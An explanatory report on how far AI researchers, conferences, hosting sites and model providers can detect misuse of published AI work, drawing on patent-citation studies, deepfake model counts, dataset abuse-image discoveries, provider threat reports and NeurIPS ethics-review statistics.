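# Can AI Researchers Monitor the Misuse of Their Own Work?

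## What would it take for researchers to monitor misuse of their own work?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers give away much of what they make. They usually publish a paper describing their method and results. Many teams also release their code, the dataset their system learned from (a collection of images, text or records), and the trained model, which is the finished system in a form that other people can run. These are all research outputs, meaning anything researchers release that others can build on.

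Most reuse is harmless, and enabling it is a major reason people publish. Misuse is the use of a research output to harm people or violate their rights, whether or not its authors intended or foresaw it. For example, a government can track down dissidents with the same face recognition software that a family uses to sort its photographs. No single body monitors how research outputs are used after release, so any monitoring falls to researchers themselves, the conferences that publish their papers, the websites that host their files and the employees who see a company's unpublished work.

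### What researchers release, and who can reuse it

Researchers would have a great deal to watch. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, researchers produced about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from roughly 102,000 in 2013. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. Most were personal experiments that drew little attention, and only about 207,000 had ten or more "stars", which users give to projects that interest them. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts a public library of models and datasets, reported that it reached 13 million users in 2025 and that the library passed two million public models and half a million public datasets. By August 2026 the library held 2.96 million models and one million datasets, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming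 Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026), a commentary from an analyst firm.

The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models there have fewer than 200 downloads each. Someone with little time for monitoring could follow only those 200 models and still cover about half of all downloads. But download counts are a poor guide to harm, since a small group of fraudsters needs only one copy of a model.

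Developers' control over a model depends on how they release it. Some offer access only through an API, an interface that sends users' requests to the developer's own computers, where the developer can inspect the requests and block users. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model in private, retrain it for another purpose and share the altered copy. Some open-weight licences allow only research, some allow wider use under conditions, and others set no limits. However, a licence cannot itself prevent a breach, and the developer can respond only after learning of one.

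An open-weight model can quickly accumulate more altered copies than any team could read through. The Chinese company Alibaba says its Qwen family of open-weight models has more than 300,000 derivatives, Fortune (2026) reported. A harmful derivative may also be several alterations away from anything the original team wrote.

### Why following it is nobody's job

University ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards (IRBs), approve or refuse research on people. IRBs grew out of the reaction to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which doctors left infected Black men untreated. Their job is to protect the people who take part in a study, and the federal rule in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* limits them to that: a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can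 therefore ask whether the people in a face dataset consented, but not what a police force might later do with the software. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that many boards decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects.

Researchers also have no licence to practise that they could lose for carelessness. Medicine has legal and professional means of holding doctors to account, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that computing has no equivalent.

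Conferences publish much of the field's most prominent work, and one conference checklist asks authors whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. *ARA* (2026), a paper on assessing whether published results can be reproduced, answered that the question did not apply because its method and dataset carried no such risk. That may well be right, but the checklist leaves the first judgement to authors, and its guidelines ask them only for a "best faith effort". It also records only what authors expect before release, so it cannot capture anything that happens later.

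At Stanford University, Bernstein's team tried a mandatory review. A large AI funding programme withheld grants until applicants had worked through their project's risks to society with a faculty panel, which handled 41 proposals in the first year. Unlike voluntary checklists, the review reached everyone the programme wanted to fund. But it too took place in advance, and it ended once the panel had made its recommendation and the programme could pay out.

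### Three things a community might watch

A research community could watch for harmful projects by its own members, for harmful use of published work by outsiders, or for dangerous work inside companies. The evidence for each is found in a different place.

A concerning project is research or development that informed peers could reasonably think likely to cause serious harm. When a university team submits a paper on identifying likely criminals from photographs, for example, reviewers don't have to search for the project, because they already have the main evidence, the manuscript. They may still disagree about whether the project is harmful.

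A paper may be unobjectionable and contain no hint of how outsiders are misusing it. The users have that evidence, and few of them have any reason to publish it. They might be a fraud ring, a security service or a firm that sells software to one. To connect the misuse to a particular research output, someone has to find the product and work out what is inside it.

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, can keep a project to themselves. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia, using a hand-picked list from the research group Epoch AI. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Academics wrote about 68% of AI publications in 2024, but they mostly don't build the most capable systems. Insiders hold the evidence about a lab's unreleased work. These are people whose work gives them access to a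 project's unpublished information, including employees, contractors and outside evaluators.

### Five steps from a project to a response

Whatever a community decides to watch, monitoring works only if the project leaves a trace and somebody sees it, recognises it as concerning and reports it. Somebody with the power to intervene must then act.

Suppose a university group publishes a model that identifies people by the way they walk, intended to monitor patients after a stroke. A security contractor retrains it to identify masked protesters in street video and offers the product to a city government. Suppose also that there are 100 cases like this, and that each step towards stopping the sale succeeds in 60% of the cases where the earlier steps succeeded.

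| Step | In the example | Cases left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The project leaves a trace | The contractor prints a sales brochure | 60 |
| Someone sees it | A graduate student picks it up at a trade fair | 36 |
| That person recognises it as concerning | The student spots the published model in a diagram and grasps what it is for | 22 |
| That person reports it | The student writes to the city government | 13 |
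| Somebody with power acts | The city cancels the purchase | 8 |

If each of the five steps works 60% of the time, all five work in only about 8 cases in 100 (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078), and the other 92 end with nothing done.

In practice, success rates will vary much more from step to step. The overall rate can't exceed that of the weakest step, so if only 5% of projects leave a trace, at most 5% of cases can end in action, however alert people are later on. Improving a single step also helps less than one might hope. If the student's chance of recognising the model rose from 60% to 95%, the city would act in about 12 cases in 100 instead of 8. For half of all cases to end in action, each of the five steps would have to succeed about 87% of the time.

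If two people watch for misuse and each has an independent 60% chance of seeing a trace of it, there is an 84% chance that at least one will. The gain over a single watcher is smaller if they read the same papers and go to the same meetings, because they will tend to miss the same things.

Coverage is the share of all truly concerning projects that a mechanism detects. In the example it is 22%, because a project counts as detected once someone recognises that it is concerning. Coverage is very hard to measure in practice, because nobody has a list of the concerning projects that everyone missed.

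A false alarm is a report or flag about a project that turns out to have no serious problem, and precision is the share of alarms that are justified. If the watchers in the example also review 10,000 harmless projects and mistakenly report 1% of them, they produce 100 false alarms alongside their 13 justified reports, a precision of about 12%. Most of their reports are mistaken despite the low error rate because harmless projects are so much more common. Watchers who report more readily will usually raise their coverage and lower their precision.

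The fourth step depends on what happens to people who report. Retaliation is harm done to people because they reported, such as dismissal, lost pay, a lawsuit or exclusion from the field. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the reasoning behind whistleblower protection is that if employers may fire those who come forward, others will keep quiet.

### Who could do the watching

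Researchers have four main kinds of mechanism. One is conference review, which takes place before publication. A reviewer who is worried about a paper can raise an ethics flag to request an ethics review by people the conference has recruited for that purpose. The conference can demand changes or refuse to publish the paper.

Correction after publication depends on readers, journalists and sometimes the authors noticing a problem. Editors and authors can then retract a paper, and whoever hosts a dataset or model can take it down, but none of them can recall copies other people already made.

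Any researcher who hears of a project can respond with an open letter or a boycott. Signatories have no formal power over the project, but they can publicise it and withhold their labour, for instance by refusing to work with the institution responsible.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a senior manager or a regulator. Insiders see a project most closely but often have little power to stop it, so the outcome depends heavily on who receives the report.

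### Two starting views

One view holds that peers are best placed to see danger because they understand the work. Its supporters can draw on a much older defence of scientific self-government, *The Republic of Science* (1962) by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi asked how specialists who each understand a tiny fraction of science could form a joint opinion. He answered that scientists can usually judge the fields next to their own. These overlaps link all of science, so common standards hold from astronomy to medicine without anybody having to master both. Authority in such a system is "established between scientists, not above them". Polanyi compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle on which many helpers work in sight of one another, each responding to the pieces the others have just placed. If one person directed them all, he argued, the group would be no more effective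 than that person.

Applied to misuse, the argument is that the student at the trade fair recognises the diagram from working on such models, whereas a government inspector would probably have walked past it. Polanyi himself used the argument to explain how scientists judge merit, by which he meant plausibility, scientific value and originality, and he thought the aim of steering research towards social benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical". Anyone who extends the argument to misuse has to assume that people who can judge the quality of a piece of work can also judge its dangers. That is plausible for some dangers, such as how cheaply someone could retrain a medical model for surveillance, but less so for others, such as how a particular police force would behave once it had the tool.

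Supporters can also point to the influence that the research community already has. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) observe in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that major conferences shape which research wins attention and legitimacy, and so share responsibility for what they promote. When NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a broader impact statement with each paper, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) welcomed the requirement in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* as an opportunity for researchers to reflect on their own role.

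Sceptics can grant that peers understand the work well enough to recognise misuse, but still argue that researchers lack the access, authority and incentive for the other four steps. Researchers cannot see what happens inside a contractor's office or a frontier lab. Their authority over one another depends on people wanting jobs, publications and a good reputation among scientists, and the contractor wants none of these from them. Even their authority over fellow academics is brief. Nishi and colleagues note that reviewers gain leverage late, when authors have usually collected the data and finished most of the experiments. Reviewers then lose that leverage once the conference rejects the paper.

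Researchers have little incentive to report misuse. Reporting takes time and loses them colleagues' goodwill and perhaps their job, while the people it protects are strangers who will never hear of it. Inside companies, nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting further, and LawAI warns that they can deter employees even where a court might refuse to enforce them. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that progress requires everyone to consider the consequences of their work, including those who would never volunteer to, and that a field therefore needs rules that apply to all.

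Both camps can cite the Stanford panel as support. Academics ran it, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said it had influenced the design of their project. But those researchers were describing their own conduct, and they had to go through the process to get their funding. The panel also included historians, anthropologists and medical faculty alongside the computer scientists, a wider group than the neighbouring specialists Polanyi relied on.

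## How much misuse can outside researchers see?

Several teams have learned a lot about what strangers do with AI researchers' work by reading patents, searching websites where people share models, and checking the contents of public datasets, although sceptics of self-monitoring doubt that researchers can see such uses. The teams nearly always relied on public records that somebody had left for other reasons, such as securing a patent or attracting downloads.

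### Following papers into patents

Inventors often cite the research they draw on, so a patent can link a paper to a product that somebody hopes to sell. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) used these citations to examine how far computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, contributes to surveillance. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and a summary from Nature Asia gives the same main figures. The study covered more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 at the field's most influential conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

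Six people read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line, including the figures. In 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, the technology extracted data about humans. It targeted bodies or body parts, such as faces, in 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents. A smaller share of the documents analysed places where people live, work or travel. Only one paper and one patent dealt solely with something non-human, and most of the remainder used the words "images" or "objects" without clarifying whether these included people.

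The team sampled pairs of a paper and a patent that cited it, so the 90% figure describes only papers cited in patents. Other papers may look different. In the headline of *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a notice for journalists, Scimex adds that "most computer-vision research is for spying on people", which goes well beyond the evidence.

Nobody could read 40,000 documents this closely, so the team listed words that had signalled surveillance in the sample and had a computer search all the patents for them. A patent containing at least one listed word counted as a surveillance patent. Surveillance patents cited 50% of the 1990s papers that had any patent citations, and 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from roughly 330 to 1,840. Much of that rise reflects more patenting of every kind. Patents cited about 3.5 times as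 many papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s, so the count would have risen 3.5-fold even if the surveillance share had stayed at 50%.

The word list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also common words such as "hand", "man", "office" and "friend". Taken literally, the rule would count a patent on sorting apples if it contained the phrase "on the other hand". To guard against such errors, Kalluri and colleagues inspected ten randomly chosen patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often meant computer storage. But ten patents is a small sample. If a word were misleading in a fifth of patents, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of finding no errors in ten.

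Other errors lead to undercounting. The method for linking papers to patents found only 78% of the true links. Authors also tend to call people "objects", with a brief definition or none at all. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but tiny lettering in a figure shows that its categories include "person sitting". Myra Cheng, one of the study's authors, called the habit "dehumanizing" in an interview for 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. It also makes research harder to monitor, because a keyword search or a quick look at the abstract will miss such a paper.

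### Is a surveillance patent evidence of misuse?

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. Their definition would cover both software that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake and software that follows protesters through a city.

A narrower definition gives a very different answer. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) counted only papers on six tasks: recognising faces, re-identifying a person across images, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. These papers made up 5.5% of about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019, and the share stayed fairly stable.

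The definition explains much of the gap between 90% and 5.5%, but the two teams also looked at different things. Acharya and colleagues covered the whole field, including papers without patents. They used a language model to identify research tasks from titles and abstracts, which can easily refer to people only as "objects". They also left out general-purpose tasks such as object detection, which appeared in roughly half of the 2019 papers and which surveillance systems also need. Their 5.5% probably underestimates the share of research that is useful for surveillance, and 90% is almost certainly too high for the share intended for it.

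Neither figure measures misuse. A company can patent a camera system and never build it, or sell it to a hospital to detect patients' falls. A security service can also use published methods without patenting anything. To establish misuse, someone would have to find out who bought the product and what they did to people with it.

Kalluri and colleagues draw on scholarship arguing that the possibility of being watched is enough to make people fearful and lead them to censor themselves. On that view, building the capability is harmful even before anyone uses it, and a patent is good evidence that somebody wants to build it. Readers who think the harm depends on how a buyer uses the system will treat the same patents as leads to investigate.

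A patent typically appears three to four years after the paper it cites. The team left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of its comparison over time because too few of the patents citing them had appeared. Patents can reveal the direction of a whole field over decades, but this delay makes them of little use to researchers hoping to stop a particular sale.

### Searching shared models

A model on a public website is easier to connect to its use, because the person who uploads it usually wants others to know what it does. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used uploaders' labels to study deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of real people. They searched Civitai, a website where hobbyists share image generators, for every model variant labelled as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439 variants, with almost 15 million downloads in total. The earliest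 dated from November 2022, the month Civitai launched, and had been public for about two years when the count ended in December 2024.

Most were small add-ons to an existing open model, which a hobbyist can train on a home computer. The researchers also hand-labelled about 15,000 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Roughly 2,080 of these were for making images of identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Just under 200 of the deepfake variants were on Hugging Face, and the rest were on Civitai. Some of the people were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

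Here outsiders could trace misuse back to particular research outputs and watch it accelerate after a release. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for deepfakes. About 2,800 users had uploaded the celebrity variants, but one of them had uploaded 975, so banning a few accounts might remove a good part of the supply.

The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and judged each variant by its name, labels and description, which are imperfect evidence of intent. Uploaders had tagged nearly 5,000 of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 77 "nude", and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders disguise a model's purpose to stay within a website's rules. But a variant could also be used for political satire, or its subject might have agreed to it, although the researchers found no mention of consent in the descriptions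 they examined.

The count also leaves out models that circulate in private groups, and it doesn't measure how many images people made. Someone who downloads a model might make no images with it, or thousands of a single victim. Others see those images before researchers do. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British hotline that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, reports that AI-made material is still a comparatively small part of what its analysts handle, but that its volume and severity have grown "exponentially" since October 2023. An image that reaches a hotline may no longer carry any indication of which model produced it.

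### Finding illegal images in datasets

Datasets should be the easiest research outputs to check, since anyone with a copy can inspect it. LAION-5B shows why checking them can still take a long time. The German non-profit LAION released the dataset, a list of 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Beaumont (2022) announced the release in *LAION-5B* on 31 March 2022, warning that the collection was uncurated and that harmful content might remain even in a "safe" subset filtered by its safety tags.

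A user reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face that August. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed the entry anyway, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). The AI researcher Alex Champandard later noticed the case and alerted David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December 2023, reported that a systematic search had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset the day before the report came out, almost 21 months after releasing it.

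Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse material that child-protection organisations maintain. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the images. Most American institutions cannot legally do so. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that can view such images, confirmed the results. An ordinary research group therefore could not have completed this check alone, even with the full dataset.

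LAION (2024) later ran a larger check with lists from child-protection groups and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images those groups already knew about, and Thiel had described his own count as a significant undercount partly because such lists are incomplete. The 2,236 links amount to about one entry in 2.6 million, so somebody who browsed 1,000 entries at random would have had about a 0.04% chance of coming across one.

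Harmful images were much more common in another dataset, but finding them took longer. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors, had been available for download since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 images that the charity knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. That is roughly one image in 1,000, so a person looking through 1,000 at random would have had about a 62% chance of seeing at least one, though they might not have recognised it. The charity traced more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier, which does not require anyone to open the images. The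 discovery became public in October 2025, more than six years after the dataset was released.

Both discoveries concerned what a dataset contained. They could not show what others had built with it in private.

### What only a provider can see

When a company keeps its model on its own computers, misuse may leave no patent or upload for outsiders to find, but the company's logs still record it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes work that its customers would never have published. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude, Anthropic's model, to design a system for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country. An operator who knew no Arabic, and whose work matched the priorities of Chinese state security, used Claude to write to people in Syria and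 recruit informants on Uyghur fighters there.

Another account belonged to someone working for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor. This user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for details such as each author's location and political leanings. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had written about a similar S2T product in 2023, after finding a brochure for it in leaked files from the Colombian military. Anthropic's findings matched their account, but the journalists learned what the company was offering from a brochure, whereas Anthropic could watch somebody building it.

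Users tell a chatbot things they would not tell an outsider. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running a covert influence campaign used ChatGPT to edit internal work reports that revealed their security precautions. Sometimes the provider knows more about an operation than the operation's own staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that set up a fake research centre. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators hired local people to carry out studies for the centre. These employees apparently did not know who was behind it, so they would have had little reason to raise an alarm.

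But a provider can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic could not confirm whether S2T's customers went on to infiltrate private chat groups, which the leaked brochure advertised as a service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that operators may use several companies' models at different stages of their work, in which case each company sees only part of the operation. Anthropic identified one Kenyan operation, which produced political posts in batches of 50, only after a tip from OpenAI. And if operators switch to an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider will have a log of what they do next.

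Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps with public traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators followed AI-generated social media posts to the website of a supposed Israeli think tank, which carried copied and misattributed academic work. A scholar whose article had been copied could also have found the website, but would have struggled to connect it to accounts in Russia.

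Nobody can work out how common misuse is from these reports. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, about two a month, but that number depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it decided to publish. Outsiders can't search the logs for cases it missed or check whether it banned innocent users. AI companies can see more of the misuse than anyone else, and they have a commercial interest in how much of it the public hears about.

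### Collecting reports from outside

Public incident databases are meant to bring scattered evidence together. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which groups accounts of the same event under one entry. The entry on LAION-5B links to 18 reports, including 404 Media's. The NudeNet page lists only one, dated 24 October 2025, although abuse images made up a far larger share of NudeNet than of LAION-5B.

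The difference suggests that such a database depends heavily on press attention. It can preserve a record of a case and help researchers spot a pattern, but it is rarely where misuse is first discovered. The abuse images in NudeNet, for example, went undetected for six years and could not appear in the database until a charity looked for them. A low count for some type of misuse may mean only that victims did not know AI was involved, or that no journalist took an interest.

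*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a more active system. They borrowed from software security, where people who discover a weakness usually tell the manufacturer before they tell the public. Their plan includes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, programmes at each provider to receive the reports, and legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to everyone affected, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

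LAION's experience supports the case for coordination. LAION complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. With earlier notice, it could have removed the links sooner. But someone who sent a private warning in August 2022 waited seven months for an answer, while LAION withdrew the dataset almost immediately when it faced news coverage. A disclosure system would probably need a deadline after which the researcher may publish.

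Even a good system of this kind would catch more flaws than misuse. An outside tester can find that a model will produce something dangerous, but not that a particular customer has asked for it. The Kenyan operator didn't need a flaw, because writing 50 short posts on a topic is an ordinary task for a language model.

Who has a chance of noticing misuse therefore depends heavily on how researchers released their work:

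| Research output | Who can see misuse | What they can see | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Anyone who traces its citations | Patents, usually years later | Unpatented uses, and whether anyone built or sold the invention |
| Dataset | Anyone with a copy; for illegal images, groups with access to fingerprint lists | Harmful contents, and publications that cite the dataset | Models that people train on it in private |
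| Open model | Visitors to sharing websites and the websites' staff; hotlines that receive the resulting images | Labels, descriptions and download counts; some of the images | Private copies, and most of what people generate |
| Hosted model | The provider, with help from other companies and journalists | Users' requests and account details | What users do on other services or with other models |
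| Unpublished work | Insiders | Internal documents and experiments | Projects elsewhere in the organisation; outsiders miss nearly everything unless someone leaks it |

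## Do conference reviewers notice concerning papers?

Conference reviewers see a project earlier than people who search patents or model-sharing websites, and several large AI conferences ask them to look out for ethical problems. They probably notice only a minority of these problems. When NeurIPS had two committees separately review the same 882 papers in 2021, reviewers on each committee flagged about two dozen papers for ethical problems, but only three papers were on both lists.

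### How a paper reaches the ethics reviewers

NeurIPS normally sends a paper to at least three reviewers, who comment on it and score it. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, leads their discussion and recommends a decision. Reviewers can raise an ethics flag by ticking a box on the review form, and area chairs can raise one too.

Reviewers can use the conference's Code of Ethics, which NeurIPS (2026) includes in its main track handbook, to decide what to flag. Part of the code covers how authors did their research, such as whether they paid crowdworkers the local minimum wage and asked people for consent before using their data. The rest covers what the research might lead to. For example, NeurIPS refuses papers whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and asks authors to consider whether their method could help someone commit fraud or impersonate a public figure.

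The organisers then assign the flagged paper to ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how an algorithm matched each paper with two people who had relevant expertise, such as privacy or law. The 105 ethics reviewers had an average of four or five papers each. The reviewers comment on the risks and suggest remedies, the authors can reply, and the original reviewers and area chair take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the conference's reviewing, can do so on ethical grounds.

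In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as a second round that happens mainly when someone in the first round raises a concern. Ethics reviewers therefore seldom see a paper that nobody flagged, even if it would have worried them.

At ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for major language technology conferences, reviewers must also justify each flag, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning anyone to a full review (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024, *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*).

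### How many papers reviewers flag

NeurIPS reviewers have flagged between about 3% and 5.5% of submissions a year:

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% |

The 2021 figures come from Bengio and colleagues and exclude a separate track for new datasets and benchmarks, which the later figures include. NeurIPS (2023) published the counts for 2022 and 2023 in a blog post, and NeurIPS (2024) gave the 2024 count in its fact sheet. The 2025 fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 21,575 submissions and 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers.

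The number of papers flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS 2022 is uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, for a total of 500. A year later, NeurIPS put the 2022 figures at 362 and 112, for a total of 474, in a table it labelled preliminary. Neither post explains the difference.

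NeurIPS took the lower flag rate in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A change to the review form could also explain it, because from 2023 main-track reviewers who flagged a paper had to name at least one area of concern. By NeurIPS's later count, 80 of the 2022 flags named none. Without them, the 2022 rate would have been about 3.6%, slightly below the 2023 rate.

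ICLR, another of the largest AI conferences, publishes the reviews of rejected papers too, so outsiders can count its flags. Nishi and colleagues found 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The conference's growth explains part of this tenfold rise, but reviewers have also become more likely to flag any given paper. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that ICLR received 3,407 submissions in 2022, so reviewers flagged about 3.1% that year. Across all the submissions that Nishi's team collected from 2021 to 2026, the rate was 5.2% (2,498 of 47,893), even though the 2021 data contained no public flags.

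Most of these flags have little to do with misuse. Of the 265 papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2021, reviewers marked 52 for inappropriate applications or impact, such as threats to human rights. In 2023, they did so for 76 of the 395 flagged main-track papers, or 19%. (NeurIPS printed 21%, apparently because it divided by the previous year's total.) The other flags concerned problems such as biased data, copyright and plagiarism, although some privacy flags may also have involved misuse.

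### When two committees read the same papers

More flags could mean that reviewers are noticing more problems or just that they are ticking the box more freely. A better test is whether different reviewers flag the same papers. The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 ran this test as part of a larger experiment on how arbitrary peer review is. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in detail.

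They chose 10% of submissions at random and recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, along with a second area chair. They made a copy of each paper and split its reviewers at random into two committees, one for the original and one for the copy. Nobody on either committee knew that the paper had a duplicate. After early withdrawals and rejections, 882 duplicated papers remained.

Each paper had its own pair of committees. In the table, "committee A" is whichever group read one copy of a paper, and "committee B" is the group that read the other.

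| | B flagged it | B did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| A did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have overlapped on about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 / 882). They would have overlapped on three or more only about 2% of the time, so the flags probably do depend on something in the papers. But 39 of the 42 flagged papers were flagged by only one committee.

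The committees gave the same answer on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%. That sounds impressive, but nearly all of the agreement comes from papers that neither committee flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

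If the two committees had flagged papers at random, each at its actual rate, they would have agreed on 95.0% of papers. Kappa is therefore (0.956 − 0.950) / (1 − 0.950), or about 0.11 using the unrounded figures.

The same committees were more consistent in deciding which papers to accept. They disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions, a kappa of about 0.35. But in choosing the best papers for special presentations, they were about as inconsistent as they were with ethics flags. One set of committees chose 29 papers, the other chose 25, and only three papers were chosen by both. The poor agreement on ethics flags may therefore have less to do with ethics than with the difficulty of picking a few papers from hundreds.

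### Estimating what both committees missed

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of coverage, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose ecologists catch 23 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 22 fish and find that three are marked. If about 3/22 of all the fish in the lake are marked, the lake holds about 23 × 22 / 3, or 169 fish.

By the same reasoning, about 169 of the 882 papers deserved a flag. Committee A found 23 of them and committee B found 22, or 13–14% each. Together they found 42, or about a quarter.

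The estimate is fragile because it depends on only three shared papers. With two it would have been 253, and with four it would have been 127. The estimate would also mean that 19% of the papers deserved a flag, several times the share that reviewers flagged. That is possible if the standard includes every missing detail about consent or copyright, but hard to believe if it includes only serious problems.

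One reason 169 may be too high is that some flags were mistaken. When a committee mistakenly flags a harmless paper, its own total rises, but the other committee is unlikely to flag the same paper, so the overlap stays at three and the estimate goes up. Correcting for this requires some idea of how many flags were mistaken.

### How many flags were mistaken

In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews. Both ethics reviewers reported an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed about the other 26%. The precision of the flags was therefore between 39% and 65%, depending on how one counts the papers they disagreed about.

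The ethics reviewers agreed with each other much more than the committees had. They gave the same answer on about 74% of papers, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.49. Taking part in the same discussions may have brought their views closer together. They also had an easier task, since someone had already picked out the paper and asked whether it had a problem. An ordinary reviewer has to think of that question while checking proofs and experiments. The ethics reviewers agreed less often on whether authors had adequately acknowledged a problem, giving different answers on about 35% of papers.

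Some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for instance because the results were badly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which they should have reported to the program chairs, because NeurIPS had mistakenly listed it on the form. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Reviewers may have been using the flag against weak papers, although a real ethical problem could also have lowered a paper's scores.

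False alarms were common the following year too. Luccioni and colleagues counted 419 main-track flags in 2022, of which 115 named no category of concern. The chairs checked these by hand and found no apparent issue in 103, so about a quarter or more of main-track flags were false alarms. In the datasets track, ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31 of 81 flagged papers, a precision of 38%. The chairs considered 25 of the confirmed problems serious and two minor, and in the other four cases they recommended rejecting the paper or accepting it only on conditions.

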